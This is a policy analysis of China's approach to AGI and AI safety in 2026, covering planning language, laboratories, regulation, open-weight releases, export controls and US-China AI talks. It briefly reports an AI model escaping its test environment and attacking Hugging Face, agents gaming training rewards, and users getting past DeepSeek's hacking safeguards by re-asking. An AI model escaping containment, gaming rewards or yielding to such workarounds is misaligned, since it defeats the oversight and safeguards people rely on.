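The officials carrying out the plan concentrated on industry. A follow-up for manufacturing, in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, includes selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the city's AI plan to 2030, repeats the 90 per cent target and adds a local target of a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan. Local leaders have good reason to focus on industry. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and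 colleagues, 2026), a set of field reports from the Shanghai conference, explains that their superiors judge them on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. A robot factory can show results on all of these much sooner than the pursuit of AGI can.

Jamestown's best evidence is also local. In 2020, the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, directed by Zhu Songchun, the scientist from the Yuan interview. In 2023, the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", including pooled computing power and research on brain-inspired systems. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions in "general AI" the same year. So parts of the state have paid for AGI research for years. But ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that the details of such local policies emphasise health care, city management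 and self-driving cars, which would make sense if officials were using "AGI" to mean large models in general.

### "Explore"

The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 brought *tongyong rengong zhineng* into China's main planning document. The plan encourages work on AI that handles images and sound as well as text, on agents, on robots and on groups of cooperating systems, and it includes a half-sentence on exploring development paths. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls it the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The same characters were used in 2017, however, so this is true only if they meant something weaker then.

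Translators have again disagreed on the meaning. *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, from EUCLERA, a European project on Chinese law, has "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", although "actively" is not in the Chinese. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) uses "artificial general intelligence". Officials probably did not mind if foreign readers understood the phrase as AGI, but a translator may simply have chosen the familiar English term. Qian makes a better argument, that *tongyong rengong zhineng* should mean something beyond general-purpose large models (通用大模型) because the plan's next sentence treats those as a separate subject. This makes it likely that the drafters had more in mind than today's chatbots, but it doesn't establish that they meant a machine as capable as a person, since elsewhere the plan uses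 *tongyong* to describe a type of quantum computer.

The verbs are more informative than the noun. Chinese planners distinguish between things they will build and things they will look into, and the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) has examples of both:

| Subject | Verb | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High-performance AI chips | 研制 | Develop |
| Fault-tolerant quantum computers | 研制 | Develop |
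| A "brain-inspired general intelligence system" | 构建 | Build |
| Very large AI computing clusters | 论证建设 | Study the case for building |
| Paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng* | 探索 | Explore |

The brain-inspired system appears in a box on brain science, after new treatments for brain disease, so it is easy to miss. The verb used for it is stronger than the one in the chapter on AI models, but the document gives no budget, date or definition for the system. It sets numerical targets elsewhere, such as about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power and 500,000 advanced 5G base stations. It also calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and a few other fields where China depends on foreign suppliers, but does not include AI models among them.

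AI as a whole has become far more important to the planners. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's forum on the plan, counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. GMF's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that the plan emphasizes using AI widely across the economy. Costigan noted in the forum that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, does not mention AGI, and concluded that officials regard AGI as a worthwhile subject for the longer term. Trivium China suggests that Beijing may be cautious because it doubts that making current models larger is the only route to general AI, or because it does not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

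*China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* suggests that the drafters probably do not really understand what AGI would mean, because the passage is so short. That would fit Dugan's view that the Politburo does not believe in superintelligence. But drafters who understood the idea and expected AGI only after 2030 could have written the same half-sentence.

### What company leaders want

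The weakest step in Jamestown's argument concerns Alibaba. In September 2025 its chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Jamestown concluded from this, and from the success of the AI company DeepSeek, that the Party-state "now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary". But Wu's company sells cloud computing, and he has given a commercial reason for wanting AGI. He argues that wages make up about half of the world's output, so a technology that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry.

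Jamestown infers the Politburo's position from Wu's by relying on what the Party calls the "new national system", in which the state mobilises companies and laboratories for national goals. By the same reasoning, other executives' doubts would also reflect state policy. Robin Li of Baidu has said that nobody yet knows how to reach AGI. Ren Zhengfei of Huawei, whose company had one of the best seats when Xi met business leaders in early 2025, wants China to concentrate on practical problems. In the DigiChina forum, Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, described a looser relationship, in which the state does not tell companies which models to build but makes it cheaper for them to follow its priorities.

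Several laboratory heads nonetheless seem sincere about AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has called it "our destination". ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates a January 2026 conference in Beijing, where Yang Zhilin of Moonshot said that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that fear must not stop progress. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, spoke there of "superintelligence", but described it as perhaps exceeding human abilities "in certain areas", which is much less than the word usually means.

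Graylin and colleagues heard a similarly modest definition across Chinese laboratories, where people take AGI to mean AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. An American who hears that a Chinese company is pursuing AGI may think it is seeking decisive power, when the speaker means AI that can work like a very capable employee. AGI in this modest sense is not necessarily safer, because human work includes AI research, and a system that could do all human work could help build its successor.

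### State money and a share of DeepSeek

A government racing towards AGI would probably concentrate its money on a few projects, but Beijing has so far spread it widely. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced one trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year. ChinaTalk's Skeptic compared this with the $100 billion a year then intended for Stargate, an American data-centre project, and pointed out that the Chinese money would also go to robotics, new materials and low-altitude aviation. Lending to technology companies has grown since, though most of it has nothing to do with AGI. Triolo reported in the DigiChina forum that loans to small and medium technology companies had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, and that some large banks were aiming to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30 per cent.

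DeepSeek is the exception that best supports Jamestown's argument. In early 2025 its only funder was its parent company, the investment firm High-Flyer. By July 2026, according to Graylin and colleagues, the state owned part of DeepSeek, and its valuation rested partly on the expectation of long-term government support. The state now has a stake in one of the Chinese laboratories most committed to AGI. DeepSeek has no conventional business model, so a purely commercial investor would be unlikely to choose it for quick returns.

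But the purchase fits other explanations. Central and local governments are seeking shares in AI start-ups generally, and companies that hope to sell abroad often resist because state ownership can put off foreign customers. A share in DeepSeek could help officials speed up its research, keep its best models in China or restrain the company. The field report does not give the size of the stake or the rights that come with it, so the motive is unclear.

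### Self-improving AI without the name

Many American laboratories expect to reach AGI through recursive self-improvement, by automating their own research. Qian found that leading Chinese scientists more often expect intelligence to develop through contact with the physical world. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad), describes a version in which engineers first build a "brain" that can handle language and images and predict the results of its actions, then give it a body. The robot tries something, and the model learns from the result before the next attempt. This loop is slow because a robot cannot repeat a physical task as fast as a program can rewrite code, but it suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips.

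Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and warns that official language is a poor guide to what laboratories are doing. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that feeds records of its own work back into training, and reported that the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax, which its Chinese peers consider purely commercial, said that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Neither organisation used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement, and the institute presented its research as a contribution to AI Plus.

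Companies want to automate programming because it saves money. This could bring them close to self-improving AI without any decision by the Politburo, and perhaps without the Politburo noticing. TC260's September 2026 warning about recursive self-improvement suggests that at least some technical officials have noticed.

### What the shortage of computing power proves

China has much less computing power than the United States. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese government could still be serious about superintelligence, even with such small data centres.

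The conclusion does not follow, because advanced chips are scarce in China. Domestic factories cannot make enough, and US export controls restrict imports. Under these conditions, a government determined to build superintelligence and one indifferent to it would both have small data centres, so the 7 per cent figure is not evidence for either. The figure also covers only one site, and Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese companies still train frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they access through partners outside China.

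How China uses its scarce chips is better evidence of its intentions than size alone. ChinaTalk's Skeptic cited an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, and argued that nobody brought them together because nobody believed strongly enough in AGI. Schaefer offered another explanation in the DigiChina forum. Local governments had rushed to build data centres to meet official targets, often without regard to demand. The central government now wants to pool the chips in a national network and control where new centres go. The chips may therefore be scattered more because of poor coordination than because of disbelief in AGI.

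Wu may want superintelligence, but serving customers took up the vast majority of Alibaba's computing power in early 2026, according to Lin Junyang, who led work on the company's Qwen models. Lin said at the January conference that American laboratories invest a huge amount of their computing power in research on the next generation of models. Lin also said that the United States might have ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China.

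The chip shortage may also shape what people believe about AGI. Qian suggests that Chinese researchers have an incentive to favour theories in which robots and factory data matter more than computing power. If so, some of China's present restraint depends on the shortage, and opinions could change once chips become plentiful. That could begin soon, since Huawei has scheduled the full version of its Atlas 950, which links up to 8,192 chips into one system, for the last quarter of 2026.

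### Evidence that would settle the matter

Who gets those new chips will be one of the clearest signs of Beijing's intent. Triolo expects the government to help decide who receives chips from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. He expects the first users of the Atlas 950 to include state-backed cloud services, telecom operators and state-owned companies, which would fit the view that Beijing mainly wants AI to be widely used. Jamestown's case would become much stronger if officials instead gave a large share of the chips to one or two laboratories to train frontier models. A decision to build the very large clusters that the Five-Year Plan only proposes to study would have the same effect, particularly if those laboratories were the main users.

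Future targets will also help show which view is right. More targets for AI adoption rates would support the Skeptic. A deadline for building AI that can do research without people, or a mention of AGI in the annual work report that makes a ministry responsible for it, would support Jamestown.

Beijing's treatment of open-weight models is harder to interpret. A government that expected a decisive lead would be unlikely to let its companies give their best models to everyone, and in July 2026 laboratory heads told Graylin that they felt no official pressure to stop. But that same month, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that officials were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Officials could want such limits to win a race, to prevent misuse or to bargain with Washington. The limits would suggest racing mainly if the same laboratories also received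 much more computing power.

If Dugan is right that the leadership does not believe in superintelligence, we should expect officials to keep treating hacking, weapons and unemployment as separate problems and to make no plans for a system that surpasses its makers. The *Qiushi* passage on an "intelligence explosion" is weak evidence against his claim, since it is only one journal article. A Politburo study session on AGI, with a lecturer from a laboratory trying to build it, would be much stronger evidence that the leaders take the possibility seriously. The instructions they issued afterward would show whether they wanted to build it first.

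## Do China's rules, institutions and companies act on the stated concern?

Chinese officials check AI services before public release and punish companies that skip the process, but the compulsory tests mostly cover what a model says. No published rule appears to require a company to find out whether its model could run a major cyberattack, help someone make a biological weapon or escape human control. Officials have addressed those dangers mainly through guidance and technical standards, for which they have had to give up little. The clearest sacrifice for safety has been a small one by a company, Moonshot.

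### What a company must test

Since August 2023, companies have had to assess and register any generative AI service for the Chinese public that could influence opinion, which in practice covers almost every chatbot. They test the services themselves and submit the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), issued by the standards committee TC260, sets out the tests and later became the basis of a national standard. A company must compile at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, such as incitement to overthrow the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000 questions. It must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5 per cent of harmless questions on subjects such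 as Chinese history. TC260 advised companies to be wary of AI that could deceive people or copy itself, but set no test for either.

The Cyberspace Administration enforces its rules. In a spring 2025 campaign, it acted against more than 3,500 AI products, so the Party-state has the means to keep a model off the market, but it uses them mainly against unwelcome content. Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin and colleagues in July 2026 that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, with comparatively little attention to biological or chemical weapons. A ChinaTalk analyst likewise observed in *China's Mythos Moment* that the government does not seem to monitor new models for cyber or biological capabilities.

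This restraint is partly deliberate. Kristy Loke, writing in the same field reports as Graylin, recalled that the State Council told regulators to ban specific harms promptly and to avoid deterring good-faith innovation. The law professor Angela Zhang (2024) argued that China's AI laws gave the public little protection and mostly signaled to industry that the state wanted growth, and that such leniency could let accidents grow into disasters. Models have become much stronger since Zhang wrote this, but the basic rules have changed little.

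For limiting AI development, the scope of these rules matters more than the test questions. The rules apply only to services for the public in China, so a company that trains a model and uses it only for its own research does not have to register it. A laboratory could therefore automate its own AI research without telling the regulator, although such automation is the route to the recursive self-improvement that worries TC260.

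### Loss of control in guidance and law

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers loss of control. The Cyberspace Administration uses the committee's annual updates to keep its influence over AI policy, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the second edition, published in September 2025, added finer categories of risk and principles for grading them. A third followed in September 2026, just before Xi's trip to Washington, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. TC260 had also published the first two editions in September, so the timing may not have been a message to the Americans.

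A company can ignore the framework without penalty. The framework may still matter later, because TC260's content tests also began as a technical document and then became a national standard. Work on AI agents may be going the same way. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that in 2026 a major standards body published a 90-page report on agent safety, which lists 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. China has only guidance on AI that escapes human control, although it has a binding regulation on AI companions that bans virtual romantic partners for minors, according to the same newsletter.

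National legislation adds little. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a new article on AI that directs the state to improve risk monitoring and safety oversight and to support research, training data and computing power, but it sets no specific test for developers to pass. Three groups of legal scholars have drafted a comprehensive AI law, but the government has not adopted one. The national emergency plan of February 2025 briefly names AI security among the risks that officials must watch. That puts AI on the list of risks for ministries and provinces to consider when they write their own plans, but it does not amount to a procedure for shutting down an AI system that is out of control.

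The courts may have more effect on companies. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) analyses a Supreme People's Court opinion on liability for harm caused by AI. Someone who sues over generative AI software must show that the provider was at fault, but the official commentary says that the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider owe. A company that releases a capable agent without testing it therefore runs a greater legal risk than before. But courts act only after harm has occurred, and no company could pay enough in damages to cover a catastrophe.

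### A safety institute without inspectors

Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. They presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that CnAISDA's main job at first was to represent China in international discussions.

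Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to a government department, has its own staff and budget, and has tested leading models before release. It depends on companies' consent, so China is not alone in lacking a legal power to inspect. CnAISDA is weaker because it is a network whose members do the technical work, each for its own purposes. The most capable member is probably the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which runs OpenCompass, a system for comparing models on hundreds of tests. Paul Triolo, who described the laboratory in the July field reports, found little public evidence that it can demand early access to models from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect a regulator's approval. The laboratory also builds frontier models, so rivals might hesitate to hand theirs over.

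CnAISDA's members would be useful partners for US negotiators in working out how to test a model, but only a regulator such as the Cyberspace Administration could promise that any Chinese company would submit to the test.

### The scientists' warnings

Several people who lead or advise these institutions have warned of catastrophe in their own names. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua and the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of public policy, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. The paper warns that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and asks governments to prepare rules that would take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. Zeng Yi, who told the Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, now directs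 the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. His group has built ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests that covers catastrophic and existential risks.

All three have some access to power. Xue chairs the government's expert committee on AI governance. Xi wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his two decades of teaching at Tsinghua, though the letter was not about risk. A month later, the Party's Central Committee called for an oversight system to ensure AI safety. *AI Policy in China*, a talk on Chinese regulation, notes that Xi helped edit that decision's official study guide, which urges "forward looking prevention".

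The order of events is weak evidence that the scientists had some influence. The same study guide classes AI safety with cybersecurity as a matter of public safety and national security, and the Party could have reached that position out of worry about hackers and unrest, without reading Yao. ChinaTalk's analysts raised another doubt, that everyone with enough technical knowledge to brief the leadership also has a stake in AI's success. Professors have less money at stake than company founders, but their laboratories also depend on the state's enthusiasm for AI. The scientists' influence is easier to see in TC260's frameworks, which use much of their vocabulary, than in any decision that has slowed China's growth or hurt its prestige.

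### How the laboratories behave

Chinese companies mostly treat safety as a matter of obeying the rules, and already find those rules a burden, according to Graylin's interviews in July. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Several people told Graylin that American chip controls make this worse, because a laboratory short of computing power will test less thoroughly. The argument is plausible, but companies that want more chips also have an interest in making it.

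Outside tests give some support to the interviews. Britain's institute found that users could get around DeepSeek's safeguards on hacking by asking again, the newsletter AI Under Heaven reported in July. Concordia AI, which monitors Chinese and foreign frontier models, reported in May 2026 that protection against misuse was improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

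There were signs of change by autumn. According to Concordia's September and October newsletters, ByteDance set up a new safety department, Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and DeepSeek described how it tries to stop agents from gaming the rewards used to train them, which is a small, practical version of the alignment problem. These steps also make commercial sense, since customers do not want an agent that cheats.

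### Open weights

Open-weight releases are the hardest test of Beijing's concern about control, because nobody can recall the copies and users can train away the safeguards. China would also lose a competitive advantage by holding models back. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Wide use brings improvements, which attract more users, and this helps Chinese laboratories stay near the frontier with fewer chips. If Beijing gave up some of this advantage for safety, that would be credible evidence that its concern is sincere.

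By the summer of 2026, China had not stopped its companies from releasing model weights openly. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July, the day Xi spoke in Shanghai about forestalling loss of control, and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to Scientific American. Graham Webster concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* (Tech Policy Press) that officials did not regard the open release of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 or GLM-5.2 as an unacceptable risk. They may have judged these models too weak to be dangerous, in which case they might still restrict a stronger one.

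Open release can also be defended on safety grounds. In July, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The defenders turned to GLM-5.2 after an American proprietary model refused to help with cyber defence. Moonshot similarly argues that open models let more organisations inspect and repair their own software.

In October Moonshot nonetheless deliberately reduced the hacking ability of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice environments but kept the model's general programming skills, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, while its predecessor scored 33 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut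 its hacking skills* (October 2026). Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November.

Moonshot therefore gave up a small part of the improvement and released the rest. Programming skill and hacking skill overlap, which probably explains why so much of it remained. Anyone who downloads the model can also try to train the missing knowledge back in.

Moonshot said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". While American companies hold the frontier, this promise lets Moonshot publish anything weaker than their best model, and the limit rises as the frontier advances. The promise would significantly restrict Moonshot only if it took the lead.

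It is also unclear how much credit Beijing deserves. Moonshot presented the decision as its own. The company must have made it before or during training, so probably well before the government published draft export controls on AI hacking tools on 16 October. But the commerce ministry had consulted major companies while preparing the draft, and developers regularly talk informally with regulators. Moonshot may have acted out of conviction, or to get ahead of a rule it expected.

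### Export controls: safety or secrets?

The draft controls followed months of discussion. In June and early July the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open ones, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Officials also raised the idea of making leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and of restricting who may fund AI start-ups. Those proposals are mainly about keeping know-how in China, but safety may also be a motive. Two of the sources said the authorities were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos, which finds and exploits software flaws, and that fear would give them a reason to stop a Chinese equivalent from circulating freely.

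The draft covers 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November and required exporters to register in the meantime. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that writes and mutates malicious software, and restrict exports of tools that help find software flaws. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains. This exemption is compatible with a safety motive, because a company can cut off a foreign hacker who uses its website but not one who has the model's weights. The exemption also keeps the company's technology at home while foreign customers pay to use it.

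To justify the draft, the ministry's spokesperson said in a published question-and-answer statement that the controls guard against technology getting out of control (失控, *shikong*) and spreading improperly. That sentence applied to solar panels and gene therapies as well as AI, since the draft restricts all of them. A solar panel cannot escape human direction, so *shikong* here must mean the state losing control over who has a technology, which is a different fear from Yao and Zeng's. The statement came closer to their concern when it discussed AI alone and promised to keep it "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下), but its example was malicious software in the hands of non-state groups.

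Other parts of the draft fit the secrecy explanation better. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. Chinese analysts told the paper that one purpose was to prevent the outflow of core technologies. The draft also covers computing clusters, which are no more dangerous abroad than in China. Rebecca Arcesati had written in DigiChina's July forum that it was unclear whether the talk of export limits came from worry about alignment or about leaking know-how. The text published in October suggests that the worry is mostly about leaking know-how, with a real but narrow concern about hacking.

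Neither motive led Beijing to stop open releases. The ministry promised automatic licences for companies that publish their models, so that they can export almost as soon as they file, and exempted technology that is already public. By 22 October, six days after the draft appeared, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), which relayed a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. Officials still learn from registration who is exporting what, and they could tighten the licences later without writing a new system.

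Chinese lawyers are already discussing a stricter version. At a roundtable in May, summarised in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, legal experts proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a top tier of frontier models "barred from public release or restricted to domestic use". The choice between those two restrictions would indicate Beijing's motive. If Beijing feared what a model could do in anyone's hands, it would bar public release, keeping the model from the Chinese public too. Restricting the model to domestic use would protect China's lead, but Chinese users could still misuse it.

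## What have the two governments agreed on AI so far?

The United States and China have agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, to open an incident channel, and to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans. American officials also describe a wider understanding on military AI, which does not appear in China's published accounts. None of these commitments limits how capable AI systems may become. The two governments' accounts of their meetings often differ, so how much weight each item deserves depends on whether one or both put it in writing, and which one if only one did.

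### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi arranged the first official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The US sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra, a special assistant to the president, and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says this mismatch caused the discussion to drift from AI risks into politics and trade.

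The two governments issued separate statements afterwards. The White House stressed AI safety and its concern about misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI and said the United Nations should be the main forum for governing the technology. Neither government announced a second round of talks.

Six months later, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on something more definite, affirming that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their summaries of the meeting. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with the agreement. The United States had made a similar promise with Britain and France in 2022, so the new element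 was China's agreement.

The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country may still let AI detect incoming missiles or recommend a response. A leader with only minutes to decide might depend heavily on the software's output. Neither side gave up anything it was known to want. But the Chinese government published the commitment itself, so others can hold Xi to it. It has not published everything that American officials have since said he accepted.

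### Beijing, May 2026

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until Donald Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. This time China disclosed more than the United States did. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in reply to a reporter's question that the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo gave no agenda or date for the dialogue.

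The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), its fact sheet on the same summit, does not mention AI. It covers an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, farm purchases of at least $17 billion a year, rare earths, Iran, North Korea, and the creation of a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. Yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not formally announced the dialogue, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews.

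Bessent was also the only one to state a purpose for the talks. Concordia AI reported that he wanted them to stop powerful AI models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. This aim is narrower than preventing loss of control, and easier for two rival governments to share because neither has to restrain itself. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had suggested a broader "race to the top" on safety, in which both countries would check that their safeguards worked before going ahead. The official Chinese announcement adopted neither aim.

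### AI at the trade talks, September 2026

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, by mid-July at the latest, but they took about four months to start. In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the first official AI dialogue of Trump's presidency would take place in September, with Bessent leading the American delegation.

The dialogue took place on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent's counterpart was He Lifeng, the vice-premier in charge of China's trade negotiations. Chinese state radio called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI "under the economic and trade consultation mechanism". Both men were economic officials, so the mismatch that spoiled the Geneva talks was gone, at least between the delegation leaders. But neither man runs an agency that tests AI models or responds to cyberattacks.

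Bessent used the meeting to work on the incident channel, and the American side proposed the alerts for national security threats. US officials made the plan public before the presidents met (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The proposal the presidents endorsed that week was therefore largely American. Beijing had less to lose from a channel than from almost anything else Washington might have proposed, and it accepted the idea within days of the talks.

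### Washington, 23–25 September 2026

On the morning of the White House meeting, Trump said that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Later that day at the White House, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In Xinhua's summary of the visit, Xi also said that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent people from abusing it or using it maliciously.

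Xi's remarks don't quite contradict Trump's claim. Xi asked for human control and for cooperation against misuse, but he didn't propose a rule that would bind either country. His request for cooperation against misuse was also close to what Bessent had wanted from the talks since May.

The White House published its fact sheet late on the night of Friday 25 September, and China released a list of eight points of consensus the next day. The Sentinel's *Trump, Xi Agree to Establish Bilateral Communication Channel for AI Incidents* (2026), which carries a report by the South Korean agency Yonhap, quotes the American sentences on AI. China's state broadcaster published the full Chinese list, in which AI is the seventh point, after drug enforcement and before the loan of two pandas to Atlanta. The passages on AI match almost clause for clause:

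| | White House fact sheet | China's eight-point list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China-US Artificial Intelligence Dialogue (中美人工智能对话) |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agreed to establish" them |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next meeting | An "exchange" that will occur "by November 2026" | A "dialogue" (对话) that will take place in November |
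| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

Such similar wording suggests that officials negotiated the text together and that each government then used its own name for the technology. Both texts pair "risks" with "benefits", which allows China to bring up access to technology whenever the Americans bring up danger, much as its diplomats did in Geneva.

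The list includes nothing about AI development. A scholar from Renmin University said on state radio that the two countries had a duty to manage the "pace and direction" of AI, but that was the scholar's interpretation, and the phrase does not appear in the seventh point. Trump has said that he does not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

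### Why China did not write "superintelligence"

In the same fact sheet, the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence". But China's eight-point list uses 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for AI, and Xi used the same term when he met Trump again in November. Perhaps Xi did not object to Trump's term in conversation and American officials recorded this as agreement. Or the Chinese side may have accepted the term only for English-language dealings with Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) was written in English and still used "artificial intelligence", which counts against the second explanation.

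The American title says "SI" and the Chinese title says "AI", but they describe the same talks because the administration uses "SI" to cover all AI. The difference in wording doesn't show that Beijing refused to discuss superintelligence, or that Xi agreed to negotiate about systems far more capable than people.

Beijing also had ordinary reasons to keep its own term, 人工智能 (artificial intelligence). The term appears in China's laws, its five-year plan and the AI Plus programme, and officials would have had to explain why they were replacing it with an American president's new name. The literal translation of Trump's term, 超级智能, would also have been a problem because Chinese writers already use it for superintelligence in the strong sense. If it had appeared in an official list of agreements, readers in both countries might have thought the Chinese leadership had endorsed the idea.

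Xinhua's handling of the term in November supports this reading. In its Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump proposes closer cooperation on "farm products, energy, 超级智能 [superintelligence] and other fields", while Xi, in the paragraph before, speaks of 人工智能 (artificial intelligence). So Chinese editors will print the American term when they attribute it to Trump. Xinhua's English account of the same meeting omits that part of Trump's remarks.

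The wording is therefore very weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, but it complicates negotiation. If American officials call all AI "super intelligence", they have no short name left for systems that outperform the best human experts, which are what most worries safety researchers. One delegation could take an agenda item on "SI risks" to mean fraud by chatbot, while the other takes it to mean the loss of human control. Negotiators who want to discuss these more capable systems will have to describe them in full.

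### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The meeting came just after Washington had tightened its chip controls and lasted about an hour. The leaders also had to discuss tariffs, farm exports, Taiwan and Iran, so they can't have discussed AI in much detail.

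China's account, published the same afternoon, names four officials who sat with Xi: Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee; Foreign Minister Wang Yi; He Lifeng; and Huang Kunming, a member of the Politburo. The list ends with "and others". None of the four is a military officer, although Xi chairs the commission that commands the armed forces.

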